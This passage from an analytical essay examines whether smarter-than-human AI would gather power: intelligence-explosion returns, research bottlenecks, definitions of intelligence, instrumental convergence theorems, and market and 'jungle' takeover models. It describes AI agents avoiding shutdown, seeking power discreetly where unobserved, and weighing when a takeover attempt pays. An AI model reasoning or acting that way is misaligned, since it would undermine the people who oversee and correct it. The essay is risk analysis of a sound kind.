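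Yudkowsky asks a similar question about what he calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The first artificial reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

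People who expect a *k* below 1 for AI argue that most hard problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance. Suppose an AI invests 1,000 units of work in itself and gets back the base-10 logarithm, 3 units. If it reinvests those 3 units, its return rises only from 3 to about 3.001. People who expect a *k* just above 1 point to the world economy, where intelligent people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential.

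Yudkowsky expects a *k* well above 1. Human ancestors did not need exponentially more time to evolve each substantial gain in cognition, and human inventors have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, as an AI could. The evidence from evolution is indirect, because what was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate *k* the way the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated it for uranium.

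### A small model of returns

A numerical model shows how much depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, and let their capability be the amount of research they do in a year, starting at 1. Each time the total research ever done doubles, capability doubles *r* times. The first doubling of the total takes one year. The next requires twice as much research, but the AI systems are now 2^*r* times as capable, so it takes 2/2^*r* = 2^(1−*r*) years. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

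| *r* | Time for each doubling of research, compared with the last | Time to reach 64 times the starting capability | Time to reach 4,096 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 years | 12 years |
| 0.75 | 19% longer | 16 years | 79 years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 152 years | about 9,900 years |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If *r* were 1.5, capability would become infinite after about 3.4 years, so the model must fail before then, presumably because *r* falls as the good improvements run out. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, as with Bostrom's constant recalcitrance. When *r* is below 1, the AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly unless somebody adds hardware.

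An intelligence explosion could also be large and still end far below an IQ of 3,000. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 IQ points, which is a guess, a 4,096-fold increase would add about 180.

Machines could pass the human level without an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that running an AI system of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power each year, while the hardware for running such systems grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends multiply AI research effort by 25 a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. The paper also estimates that within about a decade training runs could grow another 10,000-fold and algorithms could improve another 1,000-fold. Premise 2 therefore depends less on *r* than people often assume. The value of *r* matters more for how long humans would have to react and how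 far one project could get ahead of the rest.

### Tools, harder ideas and missing data

Chollet's main objection, in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, is that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture full of tools as well as a brain. Children who grow up without human contact never develop ordinary human abilities, and much of what a modern scientist can do comes from books, instruments and computers. Chollet concludes that these other factors would soon limit a better brain. In his view, civilization as a whole gradually improves itself. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

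The theorem is the weaker part of his case. When Humman invokes it in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Tessa replies that if it applied to chess, he would play no better than a five-year-old. The theorem treats all logically possible worlds alike, but people need to succeed only in the actual one.

The argument about tools deserves more weight, but an AI has tools from the start. It learns from much of what people have written, and it can use their software. For AI research, most of the environment it needs is a data center. Chollet's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that machines could far exceed an unaided person. It is a stronger argument against a single AI outgrowing everyone else, since progress in AI depends on chips, electricity and data from the whole economy.

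*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that growth in AI capability would probably slow down. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* describes the same pattern in research on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. Many laboratories could do the first experiments, but a few years later a publishable result required stacking flawless sheets with wires in exact positions. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, where one slow part of a process holds back the rest, and notes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

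As ideas get harder to find, *r* falls, but not necessarily below 1. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. That implies an *r* of about 5, even though chips are one of the best-known examples of ideas getting harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, figures from the same study imply an *r* of only about a third. Evidence from other fields therefore can't settle whether *r* is above 1 for AI. Researchers at Forethought estimated in 2025 that *r* for AI software was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table above.

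*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, a 2023 essay, raises a problem specific to language models. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.) A model that learns by imitating human text becomes extremely good at imitating humans, but no text exists by anyone far smarter than humans. The models would have to write that text themselves. On the essay's assumptions, a mind 2.4 times as capable needs 2.4 times as much training text, and each piece takes 2.4 times as much computation to write. Producing all the text therefore takes about 5.8 times as much computation, and every later generation requires the same kind of increase.

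A postscript to the essay exempts fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check answers quickly and a model can learn from its own attempts. Companies now train their models this way on a large scale, so the objection applies mostly to fields where checking is slow or unreliable. According to the postscript, AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might arrive long before equally capable scientists.

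### Scarce computing power

Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks is now the main point of dispute about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly improve AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which require chips. If a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and half waiting for results, researchers who thought infinitely fast would finish it only twice as fast.

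Defenders of the software-only explosion, especially at Forethought, reply that better researchers can get more out of a fixed amount of computing power because they make fewer mistakes, stop hopeless experiments early, and learn more from small models. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Critics answer that many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at a scale that keeps growing.

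The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the dispute in 2025 with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model implied that thinking can replace computing power in AI research. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, the same data implied that more thinking is of little use without more computing power. The answer therefore depends on how often researchers need experiments at the largest scale, which can't be determined from the companies' past spending.

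*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures how far good judgment can replace computing power. It gives AI models eight research problems, such as choosing the best training data for a language model. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate, fixed AI system programs and runs it. The model then reads the report and plans the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem is the standard. A model that reaches the best human score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2.

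OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 0.03 on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. In the example of the project that is half waiting, infinitely fast thinkers would finish twice as fast if the waiting stayed the same. A multiplier of 2.3 would shorten the waiting too, so they would finish 4.6 times as fast.

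Extra thinking also seems to save some computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38% at a 53% higher cost, although the uncertainty range includes no gain.

This is good evidence that the best human researchers can be surpassed, but the models' lead over them is small so far. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than the multiplier has grown, and shows no sign of accelerating. In Bostrom's terms, the models have gained more in speed than in quality.

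Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 final submissions by AI models and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. They found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this result reflects what a 40-hour task rewards more than a difference between people and machines.

Every problem came with a fast and reliable score, which favoured the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. The strongest humans were also better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation. But an average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert, so the models might do even better with equal budgets.

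TasteVal does not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving, and other studies suggest that they are worse at this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human expert. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. If humans still have to choose the problems, that could become the bottleneck that Thorstad describes.

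Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into two models of AI progress, and stress that the results are naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that improving research judgment alone would make progress accelerate rises from 51% to 88%. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) built the other model, and had estimated that AI's effect on research was too weak to sustain itself. When the model includes better choice of experiments, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range they consider plausible, provided that AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Even a modest role for people could therefore be enough to prevent an explosion.

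### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest cases of AI surpassing the best humans, because an open problem is one that nobody has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months of 2026, and finds no precedent for this in the history of science. In mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics was still gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

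OpenAI released the largest single batch on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. Of these results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. For 42% of the results, there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

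These results count heavily against the idea that human thinkers are near the top, at least in mathematics, because generations of very able people had worked on some of these problems and had strong reasons to solve them. But the results do not show that the models think in ways people could not. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative" and recognises one of his favourite techniques in both, though he considers the two problems as far apart as they could be. Excellent human mathematicians also combine known tools in unexpected places, and a model that can draw on the whole literature and runs cheaply can try far more combinations. The results therefore fit Deutsch's view as well as Bostrom's.

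The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems in the same batch. Mathematics is also an especially favourable field, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. The bottlenecks that Thorstad and others expect therefore hardly arise. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. Understanding those ideas will take people far longer than the three hours of computing that went into each result.

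## Why a better goal-achiever is expected to gather resources

A machine that solves open problems in mathematics is intelligent in one sense, but premise 3, that a more intelligent agent is better at reaching its goals even against opposition, may require a different sense. The premise is nearly true by definition if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, but it is an empirical claim that could be false if the word means test intelligence.

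### A formula for goal-achieving ability

Psychologists use both senses. Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as skill at achieving whatever one wants in life, while a statement signed by 52 experts listed abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) discuss both in *Universal Intelligence* and settle on a definition close to Sternberg's: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat reasoning and planning as causes of intelligence, and intelligence as the effect. Their formal version is

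Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, *μ*, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and that never gives a total reward above 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a practical test for it.

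IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it only plays chess, which is one environment among infinitely many. A crude program that kept statistics on which actions led to rewards would beat it. Legg and Hutter don't know how well humans would score, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses.

The formula treats an agent's starting position as part of the environment, *μ*, so a dictator and a prisoner with identical minds have identical scores. Stalin's career shows only how well he did in one environment, so it doesn't make him the most intelligent person who ever lived under this formula.

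The same feature weakens premise 3, however. The score is a weighted total over all environments, and the real world is only one of them. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 1 bit and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, for a score of about 0.41. Agent B expects 0.5 and 0.9, for a score of about 0.36. Agent A is more intelligent by this measure, but if the real world is the more complex environment, agent B expects nine times as much reward there.

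Legg and Hutter make the related point that an intelligent agent chooses what is most likely to work given what it knows, which may not be what actually works. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets a note only by answering "Yes". By the 13th note any sensible player has learned to say "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

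Other general definitions tie intelligence less closely to success. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an agent that adapts very well to a prison cell could count as highly intelligent even if it never gets out.

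### How an argument can slide between the two senses

The two senses cause trouble when an argument starts with one and finishes with the other:

1. A machine outscores every human on tests of reasoning, so it is more intelligent than any human.
2. More intelligent agents are better at achieving their goals.
3. The machine is therefore better than any human at achieving its goals, including getting money and power.

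The evidence in step 1 concerns test intelligence, but step 2 is true by definition only of goal-achieving ability. To repair the argument, one would have to show either that test intelligence brings success in the situations that matter, or directly that the machine achieves its goals in many environments, including ones where people resist. A mathematical proof is weak evidence for either, since nobody was trying to stop the machine from finding it.

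The philosopher Magnus Vinding argued in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) that cognitive ability is only one of the things that let people achieve goals, along with bodies, tools and the cooperation of many other people. A large gain in cognitive ability alone might therefore bring a much smaller gain in what an agent can achieve.

Patel also considers a narrower definition of intelligence, as skill with abstract concepts and rotating shapes. He observes that the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill, and that physicists do not run the world. He suggests that extreme power may be less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height. In his view, games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers isolated strategic reasoning from everything else that brings power. AI companies mostly train their systems on economically valuable tasks such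 as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks brings much power.

The point about physicists proves less than it seems to. Suppose that power depended equally on ten unrelated traits, such as intelligence, charm, ambition and appetite for risk. The most powerful of eight billion people would then be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean on the combined score, but only about 2 on each trait. That person's IQ would be around 130, and well over 100 million people would be cleverer, even though intelligence mattered as much as any other trait.

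If the same formula held far outside the human range, a mind with an IQ of 400 and average levels of the other nine traits would match the most powerful person alive. But if the traits multiply instead of adding up, a mind that nobody trusts would have no power, however clever it is. Clever people are often powerless, which fits both versions.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Patel's essay replied that human groups gain power by combining people with different talents, because a brilliant physicist may be hopeless with people and a politician may have no idea what physics makes possible. An AI could have both kinds of understanding, and thousands of copies of it could work together. Patel already accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but it would not have the politician's office. A perfect copy of a president's mind would not command an army,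 because soldiers obey whoever holds the presidency. The copy would have to win that authority, or find a substitute for it, starting from whatever position people had given it.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

Premise 4, that the agent will gather resources, rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means serve almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for this idea in 2008, and Bostrom did so in 2012. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual candidates for such means: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gaining resources, gathering information, becoming more intelligent and keeping options open.

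A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make more if it has more metal and energy, and fewer if someone switches it off or reprograms it with a different goal. This reasoning does not depend on the machine having a survival instinct or a love of money. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's version for a household robot: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

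Thorstad, who also criticises the idea of an intelligence explosion, thinks that such arguments conflate three claims: that power would be useful to many agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad, 2026). Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive a salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

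Premise 4 requires only that agents would pursue resources, which they could do by earning a salary. We can't use this to predict how far an agent would go to get them, because that depends on everything else the agent cares about. We can't infer those other concerns from the usefulness of money.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether people who expect machines to seek power are merely projecting human drives onto them, as some critics believe. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states that each have a reward, and the agent's action determines where it is likely to go next.

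For example, an agent can shut down, which puts it in the state Off forever, or it can stay on and enter a hallway, from which it can go to state A or state B and remain there. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to whichever of the three final states has the highest reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states.

| Reward in Off | Reward in A | Reward in B | Best choice |
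|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on, go to A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on, go to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on, go to B |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six. If the hallway led to 99 final states instead of two, staying on would be best in 99% of cases. The agent stays on because most of the final states it might want to reach are down the hallway. It does not value survival for its own sake in any of these cases.

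Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best average reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the better of two such numbers. If the hallway led to 99 final states, its power would be 0.99.

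The general theorems compare two choices that lead to separate sets of futures. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, then for any starting reward function, the choice that leads to the larger set is best under at least as many reshufflings of the rewards as the other choice. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can reach only one state. This is true even of reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

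The theorems apply only to agents that behave optimally in problems with a finite number of states, and Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman learned behavior is rarely optimal in complex environments. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The proved results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture at the end that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, a claim that premise 4 and the later premises depend on.

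### From random rewards to trained systems

Thorstad's main objection is based on the fact that nobody builds an AI by shuffling rewards at random. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to reshuffle the values so that this person would commit a crime, but it does not make them any more likely to commit one. Likewise, a trained AI's values depend on its training, and the number of other values it could have had may not matter. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

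Thorstad also replaces Off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, and A and B are the only alternatives, entering Dreamland is best in 10 cases out of 12. The counting argument therefore implies that we should expect most agents to enter Dreamland, which would make them easy to control. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, but this also undermines the original count, which depended on how someone had divided the world into states.

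Defenders of the theorem have tried to connect it to trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it from optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, including any based on the expected utility of outcomes. This answers the objection that real agents are not optimal, but it does not show which goals training produces.

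Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a situation it has not met before. Training rewards do not determine how the agent values new situations, so counting arguments can apply there. The proof does not establish whether real training favours the intended goal over the many others that would have earned the same rewards.

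Thorstad thinks it often does, because language models understand human morality well enough to avoid crude misreadings of their instructions. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give tumors to every living person to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what a later system would do on a long task with real resources at stake.

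*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes why a system's good answers might hide power-seeking. Training rewards gaining power because it often helps a system finish its task. If people punish the power-seeking they notice, the system may learn to seek power discreetly or where nobody is looking. In an experiment the paper cites, language models trained to maximize reward in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions.

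Tarsney takes a position between the two sides. He proves that if one option lets an agent do everything another does, and more in every direction, almost any rational agent will choose it, whatever its goals. Extra money or computing power nearly fits this description. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney also proves that no ranking of options by power can both compare every pair and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

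His proof uses two options that different agents would rank in opposite ways. In an example with ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it favour any one outcome, which then has a 3 in 12 chance, while each of the others has a 1 in 12 chance. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others prefers the first option, because it then always gets an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of success is then 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

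### The price of seizing control

Gaining power takes resources and effort, even for an agent that would welcome more of it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of Grace's own wish for some good romance. Control of the universe would probably help with that if it took no effort to get, but it requires so much that it is never worth considering, and the same is true of nearly every human goal. Whether a takeover serves an AI's goals likewise depends on how much it would help and how much it would require. Grace imagines superintelligent systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share more or less legally. In this scenario, people end up buying far too much, but killing everyone is never the best strategy.

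Whether an agent has reason to gather resources also depends on its time horizon. In another of Grace's examples, a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the time making money to invest in better chess.

The usual reply is that a takeover gets easier as ability rises. Grace agrees that a superintelligence would find it easier than she would, but asks whether it would be easy enough to make a laughable plan the obvious one. A simple calculation helps answer this. Suppose that an agent's goal would be fulfilled to degree 1 after a successful takeover and to degree *u* if the agent kept to the rules, and that a failed attempt leads to shutdown and a value of 0. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p* and involves no other losses, it is worth making only when *p* is greater than *u*. An agent that can get 95% of what it wants peacefully therefore needs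 a success rate above 95%, while one that can get only 1% needs a rate above 1%.

Greater ability raises *p*, but it also raises *u*, because a more capable agent can get more by honest work. If the agent's goal is easy to satisfy, *u* may remain greater than *p*. For a goal with no upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, *u* stays tiny, because even the most successful paperclip company owns very little of the world's matter. The reply to Grace therefore works best for agents with unlimited goals. People can also influence the choice by improving security, which reduces *p*, and by offering cooperative machines better terms, which increases *u*.

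Tarsney reaches a compatible result by a different argument. He expects instrumental convergence to predict behavior well when agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would help with nearly any goal. He expects it to predict much less in a world of many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life. If he is right, premise 4 depends partly on premise 5, which concerns whether the machine's advantage would outweigh what humans start with, because an agent's reason to seize resources depends partly on whether it could succeed.

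### The market and the jungle

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. When agents want different things and refuse to give way, power becomes at least partly competitive. The outcome then depends on the rules, and two economic models make opposite assumptions about them.

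In the model of a competitive market, every agent owns property, nobody takes anything without consent, and each earns the value of what its work adds. Suppose a million people each produce one unit of goods a year, and a machine arrives that can do the work of 1,000 people. In the simplest version of the model, the machine earns 1,000 units, or about 0.1% of the total, and everyone else earns what they did before. The machine is far richer than any person, but it cannot force anyone to do anything. Grace points out that it might not get the money, because people would probably own the machine and collect its earnings.

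Humans could end up in a weak position even if the machine respected property rights. If it kept its earnings and its wealth grew 20% a year while everyone else's grew 3%, its share of all wealth would rise from 0.1% to half in about 45 years. Cheap machine labour could also push down wages, so people with only their labour to sell might become poor without anyone breaking a contract.

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein modeled the other extreme in *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), where strength replaces ownership and a stronger agent can take what a weaker one has. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) adds an AI to this model. If the AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with everything. The proof is trivial, as Gans says, because the result follows directly from the assumptions.

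Gans then assumes that becoming stronger uses up resources, which brings in Grace's concern about price. In a small version of this model, ten people own 10 units each and have strengths from 1 to 10. A machine starts with one unit. It must spend 1 unit to overtake the weakest person, another 3 to overtake the next, then 5, and so on up to 19 for the strongest. It takes the 10 units of each person it overtakes. It stops after robbing five people, because overtaking the sixth would require 11 units to gain 10. If greater ability halves all these amounts, overtaking even the strongest person requires only 9.5 units, so the machine takes everything.

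In Gans's model, the AI begins with nothing, so its first gains in strength must require almost no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually assume it gets started through persuasion or trade. An AI in the jungle might therefore begin by behaving just as it would in a market.

Gans then argues that a machine might choose not to become strong. Suppose it could gain power only by building a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would be stronger than its maker and have a different goal, so it would take its maker's resources. A paperclip machine that foresaw this would not build the second AI, and would get its metal by voluntary trade. Gans concludes that such a machine could not make humans worse off, but this overlooks workers whose wages fall. He also grants that the danger returns if a machine can improve itself while keeping its original goals.

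Both models assume answers to questions that the argument from intelligence to power has to settle. The market model assumes that everyone obeys the rules, without explaining what would make a much stronger agent obey them. The jungle model has no rules and forbids alliances. In the example with ten people, a machine with a strength of 11 could rob each of them in turn. But if people could combine their strengths, the ten would have a strength of 55, and the two strongest alone would have 19.

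Courts and police forces work roughly like an alliance of weaker people against anyone who takes things by force, which is why a strong thief usually loses to a town. A far more able machine would have to trade for resources instead of seizing them only if such an alliance were stronger than the machine and held together even when the machine offered some of its members a better deal.

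## What made humans dominant over other animals

The market and jungle models assume how strong each agent is, so neither shows how much strength greater intelligence would bring. People who expect it to bring a great deal usually rely on a comparison between humans and gorillas or other animals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the same comparison and cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who observes that the less intelligent have rarely controlled the more intelligent.

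The comparison supports premise 3 only if people got their power from intelligence, and other species offer little support for a general rule that more intelligence brings more power. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats. If power rose smoothly with intelligence, chimpanzees would have some of the control over mice that people have over chimpanzees. People must therefore have something that chimpanzees almost completely lack, and researchers disagree about what it is.

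### Reasoning or copying

Pinker argues in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that humans became dominant through reasoning, supported by cooperation and language. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other animals get past these defences by evolving better weapons, but this takes many generations, and their prey evolve better defences in the meantime. People work out how things behave and invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a single lifetime, which is faster than prey can evolve. As evidence, Pinker cites the extinctions of large animals that prehistoric people probably caused when they first entered new regions.

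In one of Pinker's examples, Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon find an armadillo's burrow by the insects around its entrance. They fan smoke into it, seal the other exits, and listen at the ground for movement. When they had dug several holes and found nothing, one hunter pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so the others could hear where to dig. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest.

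Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this explains human success. They argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. To survive an Arctic winter, for example, the Central Inuit wore several layers of caribou-skin footwear, sewn with needles thinner than the thread. They also burned seal fat in stone lamps and strengthened driftwood bows with woven sinew. In this account, people can live almost anywhere because they copy one another accurately, so small improvements accumulate over generations.

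People need not understand what they copy. Women in Fiji avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different explanations for the taboo. Some improvements are accidental. In 1824, a Greenland hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by adding a rudder like those on European ships, but it did not work very well. Younger hunters made cruder copies, hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, and found that the hidden version let them fire a gun from a kayak.

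Both accounts include reasoning and learning from others, but they differ on which one separates people from other animals. Pinker calls it superfluous to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind. An invented model shows why Boyd and colleagues disagree. Suppose each generation discovers 1 unit of useful knowledge and passes on a share *s* of everything it knows. The total eventually levels off at 1/(1 − *s*) units. A species that passes on half its knowledge ends up with 2 units, and one that passes on 99% ends up with 100. Two species equally good at discovering things could therefore differ fiftyfold in what they know, while making every individual twice as inventive would only double the total.

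### Lost explorers and lost kayaks

Boyd and colleagues treat stranded European explorers as a natural test of the two accounts. Sir John Franklin's expedition set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage, with a select crew, three years of food and an extensive library. Ice trapped its two ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived there for almost a millennium, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". Franklin's men had about two years to learn how to live there, but all of them died, mostly from starvation and scurvy.

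The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. His whole crew survived both winters. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six, and lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's crew. But many other stranded expeditions suffered similarly, and local people often saved the survivors.

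Even local people could lose what they knew. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. This left the group without kayaks, fish spears, or bows and arrows. The survivors remembered these tools but could not make them, and their numbers fell. About forty years later, migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools, and the population grew again.

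The explorers and the Inuit had the same kind of brain, so their different fates must come from what they had learned. This is good evidence that intelligence alone is not enough, at least over a few years, but we can learn little from it about whether a less intelligent species could have built up Inuit knowledge. Testing that requires giving different kinds of mind the same culture, which people have tried with chimpanzees. Boyd and colleagues report that despite earnest efforts, nobody has managed to raise a chimpanzee to live as a human does. People therefore seem to need both the culture and a mind that can absorb it.

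### Apes and small children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) looked directly for the mental difference between humans and other apes by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking hidden food, comparing quantities and using tools. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

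| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |

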